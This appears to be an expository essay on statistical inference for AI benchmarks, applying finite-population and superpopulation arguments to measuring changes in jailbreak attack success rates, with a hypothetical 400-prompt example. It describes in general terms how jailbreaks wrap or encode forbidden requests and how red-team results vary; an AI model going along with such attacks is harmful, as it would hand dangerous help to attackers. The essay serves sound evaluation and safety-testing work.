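# Significance tests on fixed benchmarks and sample sizes for detecting changes in jailbreak rates

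## Benchmarks, jailbreak rates and the chance behind a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, tasks or prompts, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A model's score is usually the share of items it got right or, on a safety benchmark, the share on which it produced something forbidden. Benchmarks vary widely in size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) lists 164 items for HumanEval, a test of Python programming, and 5,000 for MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether a score needs an error bar when the model has answered every item in the benchmark. This disagreement also affects safety testing, where a developer wants to know how many attacks it must run before it can tell that a new model resists them better than the old one.

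Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round these safeguards. It may wrap the request in a role-play or encode it so that it no longer triggers a refusal. Jailbreaks have become more dangerous as models have become more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

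In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to find out where it fails. The results were traditionally qualitative, a list of weaknesses and the attacks that exposed them. One successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, without any statistics. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teamers increasingly report rates and use them to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked. Chance can make these comparisons misleading.

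The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts or attempts that produced the forbidden output. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used it. A judge decides whether each response counts as a success, and may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model. The chance of at least one success also rises with the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if an attack has a 1% chance of working each time and the attempts are independent, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the number of attempts allowed.

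In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight openly downloadable models, first in plain form and then disguised by jailbreak techniques. The judge rated 11.08% of responses to the plain requests and 18.65% of responses to the disguised ones as unsafe.

### The statistical vocabulary

Ten tosses of a coin will introduce most of the terms. Suppose nine come up heads, and someone suspects that the coin is loaded.

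The null hypothesis is the claim under test, usually that there is no effect or no difference. In this example, the null hypothesis is that the coin lands heads with probability 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation are true. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, 22 have at least nine heads or at least nine tails, so the p-value is about 0.021. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

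The false-positive rate is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis. With a cut-off of 0.05, a sound test will find a statistically significant difference in no more than about 5 of every 100 comparisons between identical models. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. If the coin is loaded to land heads 80% of the time, ten tosses will yield a significant result only about 38% of the time. Even at 80% power, a common target, luck plays a large part. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, calculate that if two teams each run such a study of a real effect, there is a 32% chance that only one gets a significant result.

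The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent attempts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so 20 successes in 100 attempts give a rate of 20% with a standard error of 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of its uses. It is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 12.2% to 27.8%.

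People often misread these quantities. The calculation behind a p-value of 0.021 assumes that the coin is fair, so it does not mean the coin has a 2.1% chance of being fair. A non-significant result does not show that two models are equally safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Confidence intervals lead to fewer mistakes, but the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that many respondents overstated how certain they could be that a given interval contained the true value.

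The most important point for benchmarks that Greenland and colleagues make is that a p-value tests the whole statistical model, including its assumptions about how the data arose. That model must also cover the data that could have been observed instead. For a coin, these are the results of another ten tosses, but it is much less obvious what would count as repeating a benchmark.

### Where chance enters a score

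Four things could have gone differently in a jailbreak test:

- which items the evaluators chose;
- which response the model happened to generate;
- how the judge ruled;
- what the attacker tried.

Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 prompts, screened them down to 75 candidates for each of eleven kinds of hazard, and had two reviewers pick 24 from each group. Two other reviewers would presumably have picked somewhat different items. The choice can matter because items differ so much in how often they draw an unsafe response. On plain requests, the rate was 20.31% for sexual content and 1.56% for violent crimes. The second figure is three responses in 192, so replacing a handful of prompts could easily double it. The spread in expected score from one item to another is called item variance. It adds uncertainty to a score only if the items could have been different, and people disagree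 about whether to suppose that they could.

A model can also answer the same item differently each time, because most systems pick each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. This variation is called response variance. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B, a small model from Meta, 50 undisguised harmful requests. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary temperature, a keyword judge counted a success on all 50 requests, though it could not detect that some responses were incoherent. A stricter language-model judge counted a success on half of the requests.

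Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between repeated attempts at the same question and how much they vary between questions. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from a reasoning benchmark. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on a task about reading small tables and on one about spotting invalid logic. On the table task, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more from question to question.

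Many evaluators still run each item once. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of computer-security tasks with both defensive and criminal uses, scores each model from a single run and gives no error bars. It cites limited resources and argues that averaging over many tasks dilutes the effect of any one stray response. Averaging does have this effect, but a single run cannot distinguish a task that a model always fails from one that it fails half the time.

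Language models used as judges add their own randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give a hypothetical example in which seven of ten responses are plainly harmful and three are borderline, and the judge calls each borderline response harmful half the time. The attack success rate may be 100% on one pass and 70% on the next, though neither the attack nor the responses have changed. In their experiments, this variation disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero.

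A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, which is a separate problem from chance. Wan and colleagues gave the same 520 responses from one model to several judges; one classifier counted 1.9% of them as successful attacks and another 7.7%. Running the two classifiers again would mostly reproduce the gap, and a larger test would only measure it more precisely. A judge's error rates on one set of responses are also a poor guide to its error rates on another. Checked against human labels, the judge that Maple and colleagues used wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. The 37.9% rate cannot hold across their whole benchmark, because the judge flagged only 18.65% of all attacked responses there, including those it flagged correctly.

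Chance also affects which prompts the attacker tries. Many attack programs generate their prompts at random, so a second run yields different ones. Monteuuis and colleagues repeated attacks from five random starting points and found that the success rate varied by up to 20 percentage points in most set-ups, and by 50 in the worst. They used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. An automated attacker can also test one target less thoroughly than another. In a 2026 study of attacks over several turns of conversation, *ADVERSA*, the attacking model refused to continue in three of the ten turns meant for Google's Gemini. *ADVERSA* therefore warns against comparing Gemini's 20% jailbreak rate with the 40% for Anthropic's Claude.

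An evaluator can remove this last source of chance from a single comparison by writing the attack prompts in advance and sending the same list to every model. This is not possible in live red teaming, and when attackers learn from earlier replies, their attempts are also no longer independent.

### What a claim has to allow for

The dispute about significance tests on benchmarks is over which of these four sources a given claim must allow for. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two jailbreak methods that succeed on 65% and 40% of a set of prompts. Saying that the first method scored higher on those prompts only describes what happened, so no test can strengthen or weaken the claim. Saying that the first method is better in general requires an inference about untested cases.

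A third claim, between those two, is about what would happen if the evaluators ran exactly the same prompts again. To make it, they have to allow for variation in the model's responses and any randomness in the judge, but not for the choice of items. This claim is about the fixed-set score, which is the model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. NIST calls this benchmark accuracy. The population score, which NIST calls generalized accuracy, is the expected score over the wider population of items that the benchmark stands for. To estimate it, evaluators also have to allow for the choice of items.

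Some hold that item sampling adds no uncertainty once a model has answered every item on a benchmark. Others treat the items as a sample from a larger population, even if no one has ever listed that population. The choice can change whether the difference between two models counts as significant. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

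### A running example

In a hypothetical example that later sections also use, a developer runs each of 400 attack prompts once on an old version of its model and once on a new one. The same judge rules on every response. A prompt "breaks" a version if the judge decides that the response contains the forbidden output.

| | Breaks the new version | Does not break the new version | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
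| **Breaks the old version** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Does not break the old version** | 8 | 352 | 360 |
| **Total** | 28 | 372 | 400 |

The old version failed on 40 prompts, an attack success rate of 10%, and the new one on 28, or 7%. The gap is 3 percentage points, or 12 prompts. Twenty prompts broke only the old version, 8 broke only the new one, and the other 372 had the same outcome on both.

With one response per prompt, the developer cannot tell how many of those 28 changes would recur in a second run. Some of the 20 may be attacks that the new version reliably refuses, while others may work about half the time on either version and have happened to fail on the new one. It also matters whether the 400 prompts are a list of known attacks that a customer's contract requires the model to withstand or a sample meant to represent attacks that people have yet to write.

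Is the new version safer?

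## The case for reporting a full benchmark score without a test

The new version did better on these 400 prompts, 28 of which broke it, compared with 40 for the old version. There is a respectable case for reporting this result without a p-value or error bar. It comes from survey sampling, the branch of statistics that studies how to learn about a whole population by measuring part of it.

### Sampling from a fixed list

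Mozer (2026) describes the framework in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*. The population is a fixed list of *N* units. Each unit's outcome is a constant, even if nobody has measured it yet. The only randomness is in which *n* of the *N* units the researcher picks.

In a jailbreak test the units are prompts, and the outcome is 1 if the prompt breaks the model and 0 if it does not. Suppose an evaluator picks *n* prompts at random, never taking the same one twice, and uses their success rate to estimate the rate on the full list. The standard error of that estimate is

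√((1 − *n*/*N*) × *S*²/*n*)

Here *S*² is the variance of the outcomes over the whole list, with *N* − 1 as the divisor. For a rate *p* it equals *p*(1 − *p*) × *N*/(*N* − 1), so *S*²/*n* is almost exactly the square of the ordinary standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The remaining factor, 1 − *n*/*N*, is the finite-population correction, which equals the share of the list that the evaluator has not measured.

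The correction follows because drawing all *N* prompts gives the same total in any order, so the variance of that total is zero. A single random draw has variance *S*²(*N* − 1)/*N*, so the total can have zero variance only if any two draws have a covariance of −*S*²/*N*. The covariance is negative because taking a successful attack out of the pool leaves one fewer for the next draw. For a sample of *n*, adding the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the sample mean, (1 − *n*/*N*) × *S*²/*n*.

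In the running example, *N* is 400 and the old version's full-list rate is 10%, so *S*² is 0.0902. The last column shows the gap between the two versions when an evaluator runs both on the same randomly chosen prompts. All standard errors are in percentage points.

| Prompts measured | Old version's rate, no correction | Old version's rate, corrected | Gap between versions, corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
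| 100 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

A random 100 prompts will contain 10 successful attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Choosing which 300 to test amounts to choosing which 100 to leave out, so the number of successful attacks has the same standard deviation, but over 300 prompts that is only 0.9 points in the rate. With all 400, the evaluator finds 40 every time. The uncorrected 1.5 points in the bottom row would be right if the 400 had been drawn at random from a much larger pool.

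The correction hardly matters when the sample is a small part of the list. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that it cuts the standard error by 5% when the sample is a tenth of the population and by 29% when it is half. Benchmark evaluators often run the entire list, so they cannot ignore the correction the way an opinion pollster who interviews a thousand voters out of millions can.

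Researchers trying to reduce the cost of running benchmarks already treat the full score as the truth. They run a model on part of a benchmark and measure how far its score is from the full one. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a fixed table of scores for each of 70 benchmarks, so the only randomness was in which items were chosen. Their error formula is algebraically the same as the one above and also falls to zero when every item is included. On 44 text benchmarks, scores on a random 2% of the items differed from the full score by 7.4 percentage points on average, scores on a random 10% by 3.2 and scores on a random 50% by 1.1. Some samples had much larger errors. Models built in similar ways tend to fail on the same items, so a sample that happens to be hard lowers all their scores together, and testing more models does not average the error away.

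*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee, for any model, that the score on a random subset of a benchmark is close to the full score. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the guarantee puts the score on 5,000 random questions (35.6% of the benchmark) within 1.54 percentage points of the full score. The probability comes only from the random choice of questions.

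In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) give a principled reason for measuring accuracy on a benchmark's fixed list of questions. They point out that curators often fill a benchmark with adversarial and unusual cases, so its questions need not represent any wider population of things that users ask. Their confidence intervals therefore cover only the model's accuracy on the listed questions.

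### Deming's two kinds of question

A complete count of a set of units can answer one question about them and leave another unanswered. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming argued this for decades. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review published by Statistics Canada, traces the distinction to a 1940 paper he wrote with Frederick Stephan and a 1953 paper of his own. He set it out again in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975).

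An enumerative question is about the listed units themselves, because someone will act on those units. Deming's examples include a buyer who assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. The buyer needs to know how much metal is in the ship, not how the ore formed. Similarly, a state's number of seats in the US Congress depends on how many people live there, whatever their reasons for living there.

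An analytic question is about the process that produced the units, because someone will act on that process. A farmer who compares two varieties of wheat is no longer interested in last year's plots, only in next year's harvest, which will grow in different weather.

Deming's criterion for telling enumerative from analytic questions is to imagine measuring everything. A 100% sample completely answers an enumerative question, within the limits of the measuring method, but leaves an analytic question inconclusive. Deming (1941) had already made the point about factories. Testing every article made last month still gives only a sample of what the same machines would produce if they ran again. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, applied the point to a national census, which has to be complete to serve as a count but is only a sample when the aim is to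 generalise.

The table of 400 prompts can serve either purpose. A customer may want to know how many of the listed attacks still work, which is an enumerative question that the count answers. The developer may want to know whether the new training method makes models harder to jailbreak, in order to decide how to train the next one. That question is analytic, and the count does not settle it.

On Deming's view, the developer does not need a significance test. He argued that no statistical method can extrapolate from the patients or soils in a trial to different ones, and that the statistical significance of one treatment over another gives no basis for action. For him, a p-value is therefore unnecessary for an enumerative question and insufficient for an analytic one. He did allow that a properly randomised comparison can establish, with a calculable risk of error, that two treatments differ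 under the conditions of the trial, which is useful but falls well short of predicting how they would compare under other conditions.

### When the list is the target

The case for leaving out the significance test is strongest when people care only about the listed items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving-theory test whose questions the authorities have published. A learner who knows every answer in the bank will pass, however well or badly the bank represents possible questions about driving. Wang's other example is a specific important problem, such as P versus NP in theoretical computer science. Someone who wants that problem solved is not using it to estimate a success rate on similar problems. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures*, adds the audit of a fixed collection, such as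 an examination board's item bank.

Software engineers keep regression suites, collections of inputs that once caused a failure, and rerun them after every change to check that old faults have not come back. A developer can test a model's safety the same way, using known jailbreaks. The average matters less here than knowing which 28 prompts work on the new version, especially the 8 that did not work on the old one.

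Suppose that a customer will accept a model only if no more than 30 of the 400 listed prompts break it, and that the model and the judge always return the same output for the same input. If 28 prompts break the new version, it meets the contract. The usual 95% confidence interval around its rate of 7% runs from 4.5% to 9.5%, which includes the contract's limit of 7.5%. That doesn't put compliance in doubt, because the contract covers only these 400 prompts and running them again would give the same count.

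A p-value for the drop from 40 to 28 is no more useful. Its null hypothesis would be that the two versions have the same rate, but counting already shows that their rates on this list differ by exactly 3 percentage points. If outputs are fixed, a second run would return the same 40 and the same 28, so chance could not have produced a different result.

In an extreme case Ye describes, a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half, so it scores 50% on every run. The textbook formula would still give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for 400 problems, because it treats each result as a coin toss. Ye notes that benchmarks come close to this case when a model solves each problem either nearly always or nearly never.

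Ye and Wang disagree about how often the list of questions is itself the target. Ye counts any comparison of two models on the same problems as such a case. Wang holds that in most evaluations people care about the underlying ability, not the specific questions, so they must allow for the choice of questions. Wang's view seems closer to how people use benchmarks. Giving two models the same problems makes the comparison fairer, but it does not restrict the conclusion to those problems.

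### What a complete count leaves open

An exact answer applies only to the population that was fully counted. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, illustrate this with a shelter for victims of domestic abuse. A researcher counts how many of the current residents want restraining orders. If the aim is to plan services for those residents, they are the population, and the count has no sampling uncertainty. But it supports no inference about women in other shelters, or about those who will come to this one next year.

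The restriction can be severe for jailbreaks. A developer could add a filter that blocks only exact copies of the 400 listed prompts. The attack success rate on the list would fall to 0%, with a standard error of zero, but an attacker who changed one word might get through as easily as before. The filter would still fully comply with the customer's contract. The problem may lie more in the contract than in the statistics, but the example shows why few people worried about attackers will be content with an enumerative answer.

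A complete count also removes only part of the uncertainty. It eliminates item variance, because no other items could have entered the test, but not response variance, which the framework sets aside by treating each outcome as a constant. A language model's outcomes are not always constant. Wang observes that fixing the random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, is a brittle remedy that works only on the exact same model. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found scores varying from run to run even with a fixed seed and the temperature at zero. If the model's responses vary and each of the 400 prompts was run only once, 3 points is the exact drop in that run but only an estimate of the drop in the fixed-set score.

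Deming's proviso about the limits of the measuring method also applies. If the judge mislabels some refusals as successful attacks, a complete count of its verdicts is exact but includes those errors.

These points clarify the scope of the finite-population argument rather than refute it. Mozer compares the argument with the approach that treats units as draws from a wider distribution, and concludes that neither is wrong but that researchers should choose between them deliberately. The choice makes little difference to the standard error when the sample is a tiny fraction of the list, but it determines whether there is any sampling error at all when the sample is the whole list.

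### Apparent populations

Social scientists had this argument long before language models were benchmarked. In a 1995 paper, Berk, Western and Weiss noted that sociologists often apply statistical inference to data that are not a sample in the usual sense, because they include all the data that could be collected, even in principle. They called such a dataset an apparent population. Data on every state in a country would be an example.

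A conventional p-value describes what would happen over many repetitions, but these data allow none. Western and Jackman (1994), in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, raised this objection about research that compares countries and proposed Bayesian inference instead. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution that expresses what is already known about a quantity, then uses the data to revise it. The revised distribution shows how probable different values of that quantity are given the one dataset that exists, without relying on hypothetical repetitions.

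Bayesian inference helps only if some quantity is still unknown. A researcher who asks how strongly one feature of a country affects another is asking an analytic question. Much remains unknown even with every country in the data, and Bayesian inference changes how the researcher answers. The customer with the contract and a deterministic model is asking an enumerative question, which the 400 results answer completely. A Bayesian who had seen them all would assign probability 1 to a drop of 3 points.

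Berk and Freedman are harsher about the usual justification, which is to assume that the data are a random sample from some unspecified larger population. They call the definition of that population circular, because it is whatever population the data would be a random sample from, and they remark that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary." They also think the usual formula can mislead when used by default. In one of their simulations, probation officers who have just cited one offender become more likely to cite the next. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the textbook standard error is 3.8 percentage points, but the correct one is 5.8.

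Their first recommendation is to define a population and draw a random sample from it wherever possible. This is easier with benchmarks than with countries or US states, because anyone can write more jailbreak prompts, and many benchmark builders begin with far more prompts than they keep. If Maple and colleagues had drawn their 24 prompts for each hazard at random from the 75 candidates, the finite-population formula would have applied directly to the 75, with a correction that cuts the standard error by about 18%. They would then have had a defensible error bar for a real, though small, population.

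A benchmark can cover only prompts that someone has already collected. There is no list of the attacks people will write next year, so an evaluator who wants an error bar for those attacks has to assume a population instead of sampling from one.

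## The case for treating benchmark questions as a sample

Statisticians often assume populations that nobody could list. Deming and Stephan did so when they called the census a sample, in effect treating the count as one result of births, deaths and house moves that could have gone differently. H. O. Hartley and R. L. Sielken worked the idea into survey theory in a 1975 paper, *A Super-Population Viewpoint for Finite Population Sampling*. In their scheme, a finite population of *N* units is a random draw from an infinite superpopulation, and the researcher then randomly selects *n* of the *N*.

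This scheme explains what becomes of the finite-population correction. Suppose that single outcomes in the superpopulation have variance σ². The first draw gives the mean of the finite population a variance of σ²/*N* around the superpopulation mean. The second adds (1 − *n*/*N*) × σ²/*n* on average, which is the formula for sampling from a fixed list. The total is

σ²/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × σ²/*n* = σ²/*n*

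The size of the list cancels out. Measuring more of the list shrinks the second term, but even a complete count leaves the first unchanged. In the running example, 40 of the 400 prompts broke the old version of the model, so the standard error after a complete count is 1.5 percentage points, the same as before the correction cut it to zero.

Anyone who wants the superpopulation answer can therefore leave the correction out. Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters*, confirm that this common practice is right for simple random sampling under a simple model. It may not be enough when units come in clusters, because the standard formulas can then dramatically understate the uncertainty, as Graubard and Korn (2002) found in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys*. Jailbreak prompts often come in clusters because people write many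 variants of one template.

### Why assume an infinite population of questions

Miller applied the superpopulation idea to language-model benchmarks. He supposes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a larger population, which he describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". He argues that this lets researchers study the underlying skill and not just the questions in the test. He imagines someone choosing between two models for an application that involves a lot of code and mathematics, with HumanEval among the benchmarks. The scores matter as evidence of how well the models will handle users' problems, since HumanEval's 164 problems already have solutions. A different 164 problems would have given somewhat different scores.

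Wang gives an example in which only the choice of questions is random. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to a given question. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, so B is certainly better on these 100 questions. But if A can answer half the questions in the wider population, its score on 100 randomly chosen questions has a standard deviation of 5, so a different choice of questions could easily eliminate B's two-point lead.

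Suppose that A and B would get 50% and 52% of the wider population of questions right, and that their mistakes are unrelated. On fresh 100-question tests, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 7 questions, and A would score higher about 36% of the time.

Running the same 100 questions again would not reveal the problem, because both models would repeat their scores exactly. Wang makes this point about training curves, which plot a model's benchmark score during training. Every point on these curves comes from the same questions, so if those questions happen to favour one model, they can keep two curves apart at every step and make the gap look convincing.

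### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language had the same dispute fifty years ago. A typical experiment shows a few dozen words to a group of people and times their responses. Experimenters treated the people as a sample of a wider population but analyzed the words as if they were the only ones of interest, then drew conclusions about language in general. *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973) named this mistake. A factor is a fixed effect if the conclusion concerns only the particular values used, and a random effect if those values stand in for others that the experimenter might have used.

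Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark borrowed from Coleman. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter picks some of each at random, tests people on them, and finds nouns significantly easier. Another picks different words and finds verbs significantly easier. Both findings may be correct for the words tested, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

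Suppose, for example, that nouns and verbs have the same true average response time, that response times vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and that an experimenter uses 20 of each. The choice of words will typically produce a chance gap of about 16 milliseconds between the two lists (50 × √(2/20)). If the experimenter has tested enough people to bring their contribution to the standard error down to 5 milliseconds, any gap above 9.8 milliseconds counts as significant. About 55% of such experiments will therefore produce a significant gap, although the true difference is zero. Recruiting more people raises that percentage, because it narrows the error bar without reducing the chance gap between the words.

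The invented figure is about eleven times the intended 5%, which is extreme but plausible. In the worst cases, Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) produced false-positive rates at least ten times the intended rate.

Researchers still make this mistake. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticised an experiment in which the experimenters emailed more than 250,000 people but used only ten sender names, which suggested that the sender was Black or White. Senders with names associated with a Black identity got fewer replies. The experimenters had repeated their analysis leaving out one name at a time, but Mitterer thought a better check would be a statistical model that allows for variation between names as well as between people.

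In a jailbreak test, the prompts correspond to the words or names, and repeated responses correspond to the people. If an evaluator runs ten prompts a thousand times each and computes an error bar as if the 10,000 responses were independent, the error bar will be very narrow but will give almost no information about how the model would respond to an eleventh prompt.

Clark's remedy was a test statistic that allows for variation in both people and words. Forster and Dickinson also found that the test is very conservative when words differ little from one another, so it will miss real effects.

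Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, thought that psychologists had drawn the wrong lesson from Clark. Many ran one test across people and another across words, and treated an effect as general if both were significant. Clark had not recommended this, and Forster and Dickinson had shown that it does not keep false positives to the intended rate. Raaijmakers and colleagues also argued that many experiments need no separate analysis of words, because the design already controls for them. An experimenter can match the word lists in the two conditions for difficulty or, where the comparison allows, use the same words in both.

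This criticism also partly applies to comparisons between models. When two models receive the same prompts, neither has an easier list, but the gap between them can still differ from prompt to prompt. *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) covers the case where only some items show the effect, as is usual in jailbreak tests. In the running example, only 28 of the 400 prompts changed outcome, and a different set of 400 would give a different number.

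Psychologists have mostly come to agree with Clark. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for researchers, treats the stimuli in an experiment as a random sample of those that could have been used whenever the conclusion is meant to apply to other stimuli. Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, goes further and blames the failure to think statistically about generalisation for many of psychology's problems, including its many findings that other laboratories could not reproduce.

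### Nobody drew the items

The main objection to Miller's assumption is that most people who build benchmarks do not pick their questions at random, unlike Coleman's experimenters, who picked their words at random.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced or used benchmarks. Just 7.0% of the papers relied exclusively on random sampling to choose their items, and even a random sample of an existing dataset represents only that dataset. Another 12.3% took all their items from datasets readily to hand (convenience sampling), and a further 27.0% took some of their items this way. Nearly half (46.2%) used rules to select at least some of their items from a larger set.

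Most of these papers reported no error bars, so they did not have to justify an assumption about sampling. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The survey adds that the reported differences are not necessarily all noise.

Averaging over a benchmark's prompts makes sense if they are a random sample of some real-world distribution of interest. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmark prompts generally are not. They found that models' results were correlated across prompts in ways chance did not explain. Results tended to be correlated among prompts with similar meanings and among prompts that touched on failings many models share. Accounting for these correlations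 could change the ranking of models on major benchmarks.

The objection is serious because random selection ensures that a sample's average is centred on the population's average, and that the standard error formula describes how far the sample's average is likely to be from it. Without random selection, the score may be systematically too high or too low, and no formula can recover the size of that error from the scores alone. Berk and Freedman's charge of circularity also applies again, because users cannot draw conclusions about the questions or attacks that concern them from an error bar for an unspecified population.

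### What a hand-built set could stand for

Most literally, a benchmark is a sample of the benchmarks its makers might have produced. The process is real and repeatable, since other reviewers could, for example, apply Maple and colleagues' screening rules to the same pool of prompts. But the prompts that pass those rules may differ a good deal from the ones attackers send.

Survey statisticians distinguish between the frame, which is the list they can sample from, and the universe, which is what they want to know about. In *Uncertainties in Statistical Data*, Deming (1961) gives the example of a study of typewriters in business whose frame leaves out small firms. He argues that people who know the subject have to judge whether such a frame is adequate, because statistical theory cannot settle it. The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics* describes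 a similar gap in benchmarks. If the questions come from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score is then a poor guide to its performance on harder calculations, however many of these questions the benchmark includes.

Even random sampling does not help if the population is too narrow. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often "mango" appeared in lists made up of the words "mango" and "peach". They used 500 random lists of 20 words, out of about a million possible. GPT-4 counted correctly 48.2% of the time, with a conventional margin of error of about 4 points. Putting the list before the question instead of after it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 76.2%. Keeping the original wording but replacing the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it from 48.2% to 29.6%. The margin of error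 was sound for mango-and-peach lists under one wording, but far too small for a claim about GPT-4's ability to count.

Filtering can do more damage than narrowness, especially when the filter depends on one of the models under comparison. Suppose a red team has 200 prompts that each work half the time on either version of a model. It runs them once on the old version and keeps the 100 or so that succeed. Only about 50 of these will succeed on the new version, which is no safer. If the team counts the screening run as the old version's score, the attack success rate appears to fall from 100% to 50%. Rerunning the old version on the surviving prompts would correct the error in this case, because its rate would also be about 50%, but the surviving prompts would still not be representative of attacks in general.

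Contamination, the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data, also makes the listed items unrepresentative of new ones. Suppose that a model can answer 60% of fresh questions but has memorised the answers to 100 of the 400 in a benchmark. Its expected score is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65.5% to 74.5%, which excludes the 60% it would score on fresh questions. A larger benchmark with the same share of memorised items would give a narrower interval, still centred around 70%. The score remains accurate as a claim about the fixed list, since the model does answer 70% of those questions correctly.

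A developer creates the same problem by training a new version of a model to refuse some of the 400 attacks used to test it. Comparing the old and new versions on identical prompts would not cancel the error, because only the new version was trained on any of the test attacks.

Paraphrasing gives some idea of how much scores depend on the exact items. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) systematically reworded benchmark questions and measured the change in performance. It concludes that benchmarks may be reasonable for comparing models but overestimate the models' absolute performance and ability to generalise. If that holds widely, the superpopulation argument is safer for differences between models than for individual scores, at least when the models have had similar exposure to the questions.

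### Replies to the objection

One reply is that most of statistics manages without a literal random draw. According to *To model or not to model?*, a review of the debate among survey statisticians, survey sampling is perhaps the only field in which the main method of analysis rests on random selection. Elsewhere, analysts assume a model of how the data arose and defend it as best they can. Royall applies this approach to surveys too in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*. He points out that estimating a population's mean from a sample amounts to predicting the mean of the units outside the sample. That prediction depends on the model connecting the observed units to the others, so the selection probabilities are no longer central.

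The model need only assume that the items are exchangeable, which means that the probability of any pattern of results stays the same if the items swap places. In practice, the analyst must have no reason, before seeing the results, to expect the listed items to be easier or harder than new ones. De Finetti's theorem shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. On this reading, the superpopulation is shorthand for a judgement that new items will resemble the old ones.

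Treating the questions as a sample lets the error bar make a prediction that can be checked. Suppose the people who wrote the 400 attack prompts in the running example write another 400 in the same way. The best guess is that 10% of these will also break the old version. Chance affects both batches, so the standard error of that guess is √2 times 1.5, or 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from 5.8% to 14.2%, or about 23 to 57 prompts. If 80 succeeded, it would be hard to keep believing that the two batches were exchangeable.

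The prediction also answers much of Berk and Freedman's complaint about imaginary populations, because anyone who collects a second batch can check it. But exchangeability is still an assumption. It fails in the cases above because a memorised question is easier than a fresh one, and a prompt kept because it broke the old version is more likely than a new prompt to break that version again.

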